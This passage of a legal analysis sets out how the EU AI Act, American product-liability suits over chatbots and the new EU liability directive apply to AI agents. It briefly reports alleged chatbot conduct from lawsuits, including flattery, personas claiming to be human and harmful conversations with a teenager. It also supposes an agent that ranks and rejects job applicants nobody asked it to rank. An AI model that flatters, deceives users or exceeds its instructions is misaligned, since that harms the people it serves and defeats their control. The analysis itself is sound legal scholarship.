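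A provider whose model has systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

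A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The usual formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model processes. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

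Meta's Llama 3.1 models from 2024 are a convenient example because Meta published the figures. The largest has 405 billion parameters and read about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the threshold. A smaller model in the same family has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or 63% of the threshold.

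The formula covers only the main training run, whereas the legal total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Generating text takes a model about two operations per parameter per token, because its parameters aren't being updated. If a developer used the 405-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion tokens, this would add about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and push the smaller model just over the threshold. A developer close to the threshold could stay under it by generating less artificial data or training for slightly less time, much as a French firm might stop hiring at 49 employees.

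### Modifying someone else's model

Most companies that sell AI agents build them on another company's model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed as a rule of thumb that a company modifying a model becomes a provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

A third of the computation used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it without becoming a model provider by this measure, although the same amount of computation would put a new model over the systemic-risk threshold. Because the limit is a fraction of the original model's training computation, others can use more computation to modify a larger model before they count as providers.

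If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. A company that modifies a very large model can therefore face a lower threshold when the original developer keeps its figures secret.

### What the compute count misses

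The amount of computation is easy to check but only loosely related to what a model can do. In December 2024 Meta released another 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3, and said it performed about as well as the 405-billion-parameter one. The formula again gives roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If Meta was right, two models with similar abilities fell on opposite sides of the threshold because the newer one used better training methods. Developers keep finding such methods, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models unless the Commission lowers it. It will also catch some models that are no longer close to the most advanced.

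Computation after training also does not count towards the 10²⁵ operations. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time.

The count of training compute also excludes anything a company builds around the model. Giving a model a web browser, a payment card and permission to work for an hour requires no training. The threshold therefore does not distinguish a model that can only answer questions from one that runs a company's purchasing.

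The Act partly remedies this by letting the European Commission decide that a model below the threshold has systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of business users, the results of capability tests, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a Commission guidance page, states that autonomy and tool use "can be decisive" in such a decision. Of the three classifications, this is the only one in which more autonomy could by itself move something into a stricter category.

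Annex XIII works as a standard rather than a bright-line rule, because it sets no minimum level of autonomy and doesn't say how to weigh its criteria. It applies to the model, but the tools and supervision usually depend on the system around the model. The same model might have no tools in one company's product and dozens in another's, so the Commission would have to decide which products to look at.

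### The purchasing assistant and a recruitment agent

The table applies the first two classifications to the purchasing assistant, to an AI agent for recruitment and to the dishwasher script.

| Software | AI system? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Script that reorders tablets unasked | No | No |
| Assistant that suggests a shirt | Yes | No |
| Assistant that buys shirts unasked | Yes | No |
| Assistant that ranks self-employed plumbers | Yes | Probably |
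| AI agent that schedules interviews | Yes | No, if an exemption applies |
| AI agent that scores job applicants | Yes | Yes |

Annex III doesn't list buying ordinary goods, so the purchasing assistant stays outside the high-risk category at all five of its settings. Moving from approving each purchase to setting a limit is probably the biggest legal step for contracts, but it doesn't change the assistant's classification under the Act.

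However, what the assistant buys can affect whether it is high-risk. In one of its examples, the European Commission classifies an online platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need help with tasks as high-risk, because the ranking affects those people's access to work. A purchasing assistant that recommends plumbers does something very similar, even at its least autonomous setting. If the provider advertises it for finding "anything from a shirt to a plumber", the whole assistant could be high-risk, since a listed use counts even when it is only one of several.

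The rule protects natural persons, so an assistant that ranks only plumbing companies would probably fall outside it, and a plumber could lose the protection by setting up a company. The Commission also excludes systems that evaluate offers rather than the people who make them, unless the system in effect selects or rejects the person. A system that compares three plumbers' quotes on price might therefore be excluded, but one that compares the plumbers' reviews probably would not be.

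Some of the Act's rules apply to the assistant even if it isn't high-risk. Since August 2, 2026, the Act's transparency rules have applied to AI agents that interact with people. The assistant may therefore have to make clear that it is an AI system when it negotiates with a human seller, which it does only at its most autonomous setting. The Act also bans certain kinds of harmful manipulation, which could matter if a provider secretly configures the assistant to favour particular shops. But the ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and paying a few euros too much for a shirt is unlikely to qualify.

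An AI agent might organise applicants' CVs in a database, check professional licences against an official register, score the applicants, schedule interviews and send emails. The draft guidelines' examples of exempt systems cover all of these tasks except the scoring. But the whole agent is high-risk because the tasks form one process that selects people for interview. If the provider removed the scoring and left recruiters to choose whom to interview, the agent would probably be exempt, even if it emailed hundreds of people a day without supervision.

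Whether software is high-risk also depends on who uses it. An employment agency's software for matching people with vacancies is high-risk, but similar software that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies for herself is not, because she controls it and the employer never sees the results. A person's own AI agent can therefore have more freedom than an employer's, which seems reasonable when the main concern is the employer's power over applicants.

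The third classification treats the two products alike. If the purchasing assistant and the recruitment agent run on the same model, and training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the model's developer has the systemic-risk duties in both cases. The companies that built the products take on those duties only if they retrain the model heavily.

### Whether AI agents need their own category

The European Commission holds that AI agents are not a separate category under the Act and that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover" them. An AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission notes that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently. It calls its views preliminary, says it is monitoring developments, and has invited bids for work on testing the safety of AI agents.

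There are good practical reasons to classify AI systems by purpose instead of creating a category for AI agents. Such a category would need a threshold of autonomy, which would be hard to measure and easy to game. Classifying a recruitment tool by its purpose avoids both problems, because the tool is high-risk with or without a screen where a person approves its decisions.

The Act can cover an AI system yet impose few duties on its provider. An AI agent that controls somebody's bank account and email could do serious damage, but if its purpose isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, its provider might have to do little more than disclose that it is an AI system. The Commission can add new uses to the list, but only within the eight existing areas. Ordinary shopping doesn't fit easily into any of them, so a rule for autonomous purchasing would probably require new legislation.

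Intended purpose is also a poor fit for software that chooses its own steps. Suppose a café owner tells a general AI agent to "sort out staffing for the summer". The agent might advertise the jobs, rank the applicants and reject most of them, although the owner never asked it to rank anyone. Whether this use is high-risk depends on documents the provider wrote beforehand. If those documents present the agent as suitable for everything, it is high-risk even for people who only use it to book restaurants. If they carefully exclude hiring, the agent isn't high-risk as supplied, but the café owner may have become the provider of a high-risk system by giving that instruction.

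This objection is stronger than the false claim that AI agents fall outside the Act's definitions. Legislators could address it without adding a category based on autonomy. They could attach duties to particular actions, such as rejecting an applicant or making an irreversible payment, and apply those duties whenever an AI agent takes such an action, whatever purpose its provider intended. These duties wouldn't determine who pays compensation when something goes wrong. The AI Act doesn't either, because the EU deals with compensation in separate liability laws.

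## Product or service: chatbots in American courts

In the United States, people who say a chatbot injured them or a relative are suing under product liability rules, which judges developed for goods such as bottles and cars. Chatbot companies reply that those rules cover products and that a chatbot is a service.

### Why strict liability covers products

In 1944 the California Supreme Court decided the case of a waitress who was hurt when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued that she shouldn't have to prove the bottler had been careless. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, he reasoned that manufacturers can guard against hazards the public can't anticipate, and can insure against injuries as a cost of doing business. It was also hard for injured people to prove carelessness in a factory they had never visited. The court adopted this rule,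 called strict liability, in 1963, and most other states followed.

These reasons are weaker for services. A client usually deals with an accountant directly, the accountant does the work for that client in particular, and it is fairly easy to find out who made a mistake.

The usual definition of a product comes from Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American case law that courts often follow but don't have to. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Services don't count, even when a business sells them.

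A chatbot fits this definition awkwardly because it is intangible and no two users have the same conversation with it. But its developer releases the same software to millions of people who cannot inspect it, so Traynor's reasons apply to the chatbot about as well as they did to the bottle.

### Why courts kept ideas out

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. It treated the book's paper and binding as a product, but not the information in it, and feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. They added that software that fails to produce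 the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

Another appeals court applied the rule about information to an algorithm in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). New Jersey judges used a risk score to help them decide whom to release before trial, and a man they released allegedly killed Christian Rodgers a few days later. His mother sued the foundation behind the score. The court held that the score wasn't a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation didn't distribute it commercially and because the score gave judges information and recommendations. The first reason wouldn't help a company that sells chatbot subscriptions, but the second might help the maker of any chatbot that only gives advice.

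### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI-generated characters, in April 2023. According to a complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on the app, grew withdrawn, and came to believe that a character he was attached to was real. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

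In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the company argued that its app was a service rather than a product. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had little state law to guide it, because Florida follows an older Restatement that gives only examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. They had rejected claims that a video game and the Dungeons & Dragons rulebooks were defective because of the ideas in them. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case alleging that it had distracted a driver, because the claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it conveyed.

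Garcia's complaint objected both to what the chatbots said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and to how the app was designed. She said it didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content. In May 2025 Conway ruled that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

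Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but wrote that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning favors plaintiffs. If a missing safeguard is enough to make harm from words count as harm from design, a lawyer can probably find a missing safeguard to blame for almost any harmful conversation.

Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and tailored computing services, and Conway also let her pursue Google as the maker of a component. Many AI agents run on another company's model, so this part of the ruling could matter as much as the product label. Conway wrote, however, that merely using similar technology that Google had made public would not have made Google a component supplier.

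Conway ruled on the pleadings, a stage at which a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides whether they would support a claim. Nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. A court filing on January 7, 2026, showed that the parties had agreed to settle, and the defendants also settled four cases in other states, according to ABC 17 News. The documents didn't disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it doesn't bind other judges.

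### Sorting five alleged defects

Conway didn't set out a test for telling design from expression. One way to apply her distinction is to ask whether somebody could describe the defect without quoting the chatbot.

| Alleged defect | Describable without quoting the chatbot? | Likely side |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Yes | Design |
| No cut-off in a crisis | Mostly, though the trigger depends on what people write | Design |
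| A persona that claims to be human | Partly | Design, if the developer built it in |
| Flattering replies | Only as a pattern over many conversations | Disputed |
| One harmful sentence | No | Expression |

The missing age check is the easiest to treat as a product defect, because it doesn't depend on what the app's characters say. A crisis cut-off has to interpret a conversation, but it works like a safety switch. A plaintiff can argue that it should have ended the conversation and need not claim that any particular reply was defective.

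A persona that claims to be human is harder to classify. Conway counted human mannerisms as design, and the complaint described characters that showed "typing" dots and insisted they were real people. The dots are part of the interface, but the claim to be a real person is text, and Character.AI users can write descriptions for their own characters. If a user described a character as a human nurse, the developer could say the claim came from the user. But the developer still decided whether the app would override that description when someone sincerely asks if the character is human.

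Flattery comes closest to the middle between expression and product defect. No single compliment is a defect, and a newspaper columnist who tells readers what they want to hear is plainly expressing something. But a developer can run the same thousand conversations through two versions of a model and count how often each endorses a user's false belief. If retraining lowers the count, the flattery looks like a measurable property of the software, like a car's stopping distance.

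A chatbot's harmful sentence is most like the text of the encyclopedia, so a plaintiff's lawyer would sue over the lack of a filter that would have caught the sentence, rather than over the sentence itself. Plaintiffs, like firms, have a reason to describe a system in a way that puts it in the category that suits them.

### Goldman's objection

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the distinction is "completely nonsensical". He gives three reasons in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. First, an app's design is part of what its developer expresses, so the First Amendment should protect it. Second, the line between a defect in an app and an idea in it is an illusion, because nobody can discuss the defect without discussing what the app does. Third, courts may lack the constitutional power to make developers fix the supposed defects, since the government could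 not impose mandatory age checks online.

Later events have weakened the third reason most. Goldman had qualified it with "until we hear otherwise", and about a month after the *Garcia* ruling the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. That decision covers sexual material, which Garcia complained about, but it doesn't establish that the government may require age checks for every chatbot.

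His second reason is too broad as he states it, because nobody can discuss a defective brake without discussing what a car does, either. It is stronger when applied to chatbots, which do almost nothing but produce words. A social media company can separate its notifications from its users' posts, whereas a chatbot's developer supplies both the software and the text.

The first reason depends on whether anyone is expressing anything. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the app's output was speech, partly because it was unclear whether a human had made an expressive choice. Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only open question is whose speech they are. He is probably right that courts will have trouble denying that chatbot replies are speech of some kind. But that wouldn't protect every design choice behind them, just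 as a publisher can be liable for binding its books with poisonous glue even though the words in them are speech.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a practical difficulty for plaintiffs. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a generative system chooses one word over another. A plaintiff who has to propose a safer design therefore can't point to a faulty line of code. This is less of an obstacle when the proposal is an age check or a cut-off, which engineers can add without explaining how the model chooses its words. Not knowing why the system chooses its words also makes it harder for a developer to claim them as its own expression.

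### Judging each feature separately

Some courts have avoided classifying a whole platform. In November 2023, the federal judge in charge of lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over harm to young users declined to rule on whether their platforms were products. She considered each challenged feature separately, asking whether people use it like tangible property or whether it is closer to ideas and content. According to SCOCAblog, parental controls, limits on session length and photo filters could qualify as products. Some have obvious physical counterparts, such as child locks and timers.

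Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as the same reasoning applied to a chatbot. This approach answers part of Goldman's objection. A court doesn't need a rule that classifies every conceivable feature if it can classify the ones in the case, and an age check is easy to classify even if flattery isn't. But nobody can know in advance whether the chatbot as a whole is a product. In a single trial over one death, a developer may face strict liability for the chatbot's memory settings and a negligence standard for its replies.

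California's state courts have tended to classify platforms as a whole. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (March 2023), a trial court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" because it connects its users. The court didn't consider whether the recommendation algorithm or the newsfeed might be a product on its own, so its ruling conflicts with the federal one less than it seems to.

Another California judge, who handles the state's coordinated social media cases, went further and dismissed the product liability claims because social media platforms are not tangible. The judge compared the claims to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole" and thought negligence was better suited to new technology. A third judge, in a case about fentanyl sales on Snapchat, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed.

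None of these trial court rulings binds the other courts, and the social media cases continued even after plaintiffs lost the argument that the platforms were products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, although no product liability claim had reached the jury. Garcia's negligence claim also survived in Florida, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. A plaintiff with good evidence of what a company knew may therefore not need the product label, which matters more to one who can show that a design was dangerous but not that anyone was careless.

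### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The largest test is now in San Francisco. In November 2025, plaintiffs in several lawsuits against OpenAI asked California's courts to handle their cases together as the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". They alleged defects including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and round-the-clock availability. Constant availability would be an odd defect in most products, and courts may well doubt that it is one here, but the plaintiffs argue that a chatbot that is always there can replace human relationships.

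OpenAI supported coordination, while the plaintiffs in two cases opposed it. On February 3, 2026, a judge granted the request to coordinate twelve cases, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The proceeding is officially titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (JCCP 5431). The title is not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI's filings call it "a software-based service", according to National Law Review.

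There were about two dozen cases by July, when lawyers at a hearing told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 before him. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) still described product or service as a central legal question at that point, and OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service. Schulman can follow the whole-platform rulings of his California colleagues or the feature-by-feature approach, and there is no appellate decision on chatbots to guide him.

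OpenAI has publicly called ChatGPT a product. When eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections into our product", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is much weaker evidence than Tesla's conflicting descriptions of its cars, because businesses call almost anything they sell a product, including bank accounts.

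The states' lawsuits also show how a plaintiff can avoid classifying a chatbot as a product or a service, by relying on consumer protection law, which generally covers both goods and services. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta, which Meta settled in August.

Some of OpenAI's defences don't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. In a Florida lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A court that called ChatGPT a product would still have to consider that another person chose to commit the crime.

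### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the classification by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue too. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. The EU has already added software to its product liability law.

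Under the bill, a developer could no longer get a case dismissed by calling its chatbot a service, regardless of how autonomous the system was. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the harm. Congress also cannot override the First Amendment, so a developer sued over a harmful sentence could still argue that the sentence was protected speech, and the dispute over design and expression would continue on constitutional grounds.

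The law professor John McGinnis opposes strict liability for AI altogether. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he argues that it presumes courts know more than they do and could discourage systems that do more good than harm. A jury hearing an injured person's case does not meet the people the chatbot helped.

This worry is serious, but it applies fully only to a rule that makes developers pay for every injury, and design-defect law is usually milder. Under one of California's two tests, a jury asks whether the benefits of the challenged design outweigh its risks, given the cost of a safer alternative. A developer could present evidence that its chatbot helps lonely people, but it would have to show that the challenged feature itself helps them, which may be difficult when the alleged defect is a missing age check.

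### When the chatbot also acts

Most of these lawsuits concern conversations, but ChatGPT can now also take actions. OpenAI began adding its Dots agents to it in October 2026. One of the coordinated complaints already alleges an action, claiming that ChatGPT agreed to schedule a teenager's social media posts to appear after his death.

Suppose a home assistant wrongly concludes that a house can go unheated during a freezing week. If it tells the owner so and she turns the heating off, the pipes burst because she believed it, much as the mushroom pickers believed the encyclopedia. If the assistant turns the heating off itself, the damage doesn't depend on anyone believing it, so the argument about ideas largely no longer applies, and the assistant is like a faulty thermostat. The assistant may have made the same mistake for the same reason in both cases, with only its permissions differing.

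More autonomy should therefore make strict liability easier to apply, at least where courts exempt expression. But it could also help developers argue that they provide a service. A company whose assistant runs a home's heating all winter could say that it manages the house as a caretaker would, and a human caretaker is liable only for negligence. Courts have already divided over a similar argument about Uber. Two courts in California found that the app's main purpose was to provide a transport service, while a federal court held that the app itself was a product.

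SCOCAblog gives a good reason to treat automated systems as products, which is that they remove the human from the work. A human caretaker uses judgment about one house, and a client can ask him what he was thinking. An AI assistant doing the same job runs the same software in every house, so one flaw could burst pipes all over a city in the same week. Strict liability was meant for very similar situations.

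Even if the assistant were called a product, strict liability would not cover many of its mistakes. It generally applies to physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, not to purely financial loss. Damage from burst pipes would qualify, and so might an injury from the wrong medicine, if the assistant had ordered it. If an AI agent bought a shirt against its user's instructions, the loss would be purely financial, and the user would have to rely mainly on contract law.

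## Software as a product: the EU's new liability directive

EU legislators have settled by statute whether software is a product, a question American judges are still deciding case by case. From December 9, 2026, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to treat software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online by subscription, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. An AI system's developer counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's AI agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

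A digital service counts as a component if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the product's manufacturer controls the service. These "related services" include the supply of traffic data to a navigation system and a voice assistant that operates household appliances.

Software doesn't have to be autonomous, or even an AI system, for the directive to apply. The dishwasher script, which falls outside the AI Act because it infers nothing, is a product if a company sells it. A European court with a case like *Garcia* could therefore proceed without debating whether an app is a product. It would still face a version of the dispute over design and expression, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product.

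### The start date and the national laws

The directive's original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026" and kept the 1985 rules for products placed on the market "before that date". A product placed on the market on December 9 itself would have fallen under neither set of rules. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction now makes the directive apply to products placed on the market after December 8.

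The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Slovakia and the Netherlands were then on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27. Austria had only a ministry draft on December 4.

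Delay in implementing the directive matters because an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself when suing a company. Until her country changes its law, she has to sue under the old one, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### When an AI agent is defective

Suppose the purchasing assistant, set to buy within a limit, orders a heated blanket that regulators recalled last month. The blanket catches fire and burns the user's daughter. She can claim from the blanket's manufacturer or, if that company is outside the EU, from the importer. If the importer is bankrupt, she may want to claim from the assistant's provider.

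For that, the assistant must itself be defective, meaning it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public has a right to expect. If the recall was in a public database, a court could reasonably expect software that shops by itself to check it. If nobody had yet reported a problem with the blanket, the assistant was probably not defective. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects courts will have to work out which software errors justify a claim.

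This test is a standard that can take account of autonomy without a threshold. The public can probably expect more checking from an assistant that buys without being asked than from one that fills a basket for the user to inspect. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. The provider therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that nobody programmed the assistant to choose that blanket.

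If the girl's father had approved the order for the blanket with his fingerprint, the assistant would still be a product under the directive. By contrast, enough human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR or California's rules. A warning to check every order can't make an unsafe assistant safe, and the directive's preamble even treats some lapses of concentration as foreseeable use.

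The approval can still affect how much the provider pays. If the blanket had burned the father, a court could reduce his compensation because he was careless. But his daughter approved nothing, and a third party's carelessness, here her father's, doesn't reduce what the provider owes her. An approval screen that users ignore can therefore reduce the provider's liability to those users, but not to the people they live with.

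If the fault lies in a model that another company supplied, the model's developer is also liable, as the manufacturer of a component. The daughter can claim the full amount from either company. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an opinion from the chamber that represents the German states, drew attention to the financial burden on component makers. They have a defence if the fault came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. Small software companies can also agree with the manufacturer that it won't recover the compensation from them. Large model developers remain exposed, but they can probably afford insurance better than most.

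### Responsibility after release

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence suits products that stay the same after sale better than software that changes every few weeks. It does not apply when the defect comes from software, a related service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the assistant checked recalls at launch and a later update broke the check, the provider is responsible.

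The directive doesn't oblige providers to publish updates, but a provider can be liable for harm that a necessary update would have prevented. Publishing an improved version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so providers have less reason to fear releasing fixes. A provider could game the rules and regain the defence by selling an AI agent that it has no means of updating, but this is hardly practical for an assistant that runs in the cloud.

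Claims expire ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Ordinary updates don't restart this period, but a "substantial modification" does, and an AI system can modify itself substantially through continuous learning. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

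Adding a mode that lets an AI assistant buy things without approval would seem to be a substantial modification. But a provider that described such a mode in its first risk assessment could argue that it had foreseen the change and that the change is therefore not substantial. This gives providers a reason to list every feature they might add. The same argument could matter during the transition, because an assistant launched before December 9 probably comes under the new rules once its provider modifies it substantially.

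### What the injured person has to prove

The daughter still has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. Most of the evidence is on the provider's computers, but once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose what is relevant and to compile new documents that explain it. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the assistant failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, like the one that injured the Californian waitress.

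A further presumption applies to complex technology. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, the causal link, or both are likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

Suppose that, on the evidence, there is a 60% chance that the assistant was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the burns. A court that normally demands a high degree of probability would reject the claim. With the presumptions, the daughter could win even though the chance that the assistant was defective and the defect caused the burns is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

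Germany's main industry federation, BDI (2026), objects that the reform tilts a balanced system against manufacturers, creates legal uncertainty and invites abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (DIHK, 2026), from the chambers of commerce, raises the issue of procedural fairness and also addresses disclosure.

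The 36% figure is their best argument, though American courts accept similar arithmetic when they ask whether each element of a claim is more likely than not. The provider can also rebut every presumption, for example with logs showing that the recall check ran and found nothing. Disclosure must be proportionate, courts can restrict access to trade secrets, and defendants can also demand evidence from claimants. An honest provider with good records seems fairly safe, but a provider that kept no logs may struggle to rebut the presumptions.

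BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, had argued for fully reversing the burden of proof. The preamble rejects this to keep the division of risk fair. Under a full reversal, a provider would have to disprove a defect even when only the claimant knew what had happened. The consumer side has a better case on small claims. The directive abolishes the old €500 threshold for property damage, but few people will pay to litigate over an AI company's logs to recover a few hundred euros.

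### Defects that nobody could have found

Even if the daughter proves a defect, the provider escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered it with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The provider's own knowledge is irrelevant. This "development-risk defence" could be valuable to AI companies, which can't test their agents in every situation.

The defence is hard to reconcile with the preamble's statement on unexpected behaviour, and much will depend on how a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that the assistant misses recalls when a listing mixes two languages, but anyone could have discovered that it sometimes buys recalled goods. The defence also weakens over time, because the relevant knowledge includes what emerges while the provider still controls the software.

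Consumer advocates object that the defence leaves the injured person to bear the losses from a company's experiment. Supporters answer that companies can neither prevent nor sensibly insure against a defect that nobody can find. The directive lets countries keep existing exceptions to the defence and create new ones for specific kinds of product. Covington (2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland, which has long disallowed it, would continue to do so under its draft law. The daughter would therefore have a stronger claim in Finland than in Germany.

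### Wasted money

Suppose the assistant misreads a message and spends €900 on non-refundable concert tickets. This is a pure economic loss, meaning it doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data. Neither the directive nor American strict liability covers it. In every row of the table, the assistant is assumed to have been defective.

| What happens | Does the directive cover the loss? |
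|---|---|
| The blanket burns the daughter | Yes |
| The fire ruins the family's sofa | Yes |
| The assistant deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes |
| The assistant deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because she used them for work |
| The assistant wastes €900 on tickets | No |
| The assistant gives a stranger the user's address | No, not by itself |

If burns cost an adult victim €900 in wages, she can recover the money because the loss follows from an injury. The directive also makes an odd distinction between property and data. If a fire destroys a freelancer's laptop, used both privately and for work, she can claim for the laptop but not for the work files on it.

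Legislators had reasons to exclude purely financial losses from the directive. One pricing error in a popular assistant could cost millions of people a few euros each, and contract law already deals with unwanted purchases. But wasted money is by far the most likely harm from a purchasing assistant. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any losses themselves, ActuIA reports. The directive would stop a provider from using such a term to avoid liability for burns, but not for the money wasted on unwanted concert tickets.

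The directive also excludes discrimination. A job applicant rejected by biased software cannot claim compensation under it, even though the AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk.

### Ways to stay outside the directive

The exclusion of information follows an older line of cases. In 2021 the CJEU refused to treat a newspaper as a defective product after its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A provider whose assistant only recommends blankets could argue that it also just gave bad advice, which gives providers a reason not to let their assistants make purchases. The argument may well fail. The directive's preamble treats the contents of files such as e-books as information, but live traffic data as part of a navigation system, and a recommendation that software works out for one user is more like the traffic data.

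Services "as such" are also outside the directive. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. In his view, she doesn't become a manufacturer and is liable for mistakes in the letters under the existing rules. A company could therefore stay outside the directive by keeping its purchasing software in-house and selling a shopping service instead. This works best with software from another supplier, because a company that builds an AI agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer and can become liable once it first uses the agent commercially.

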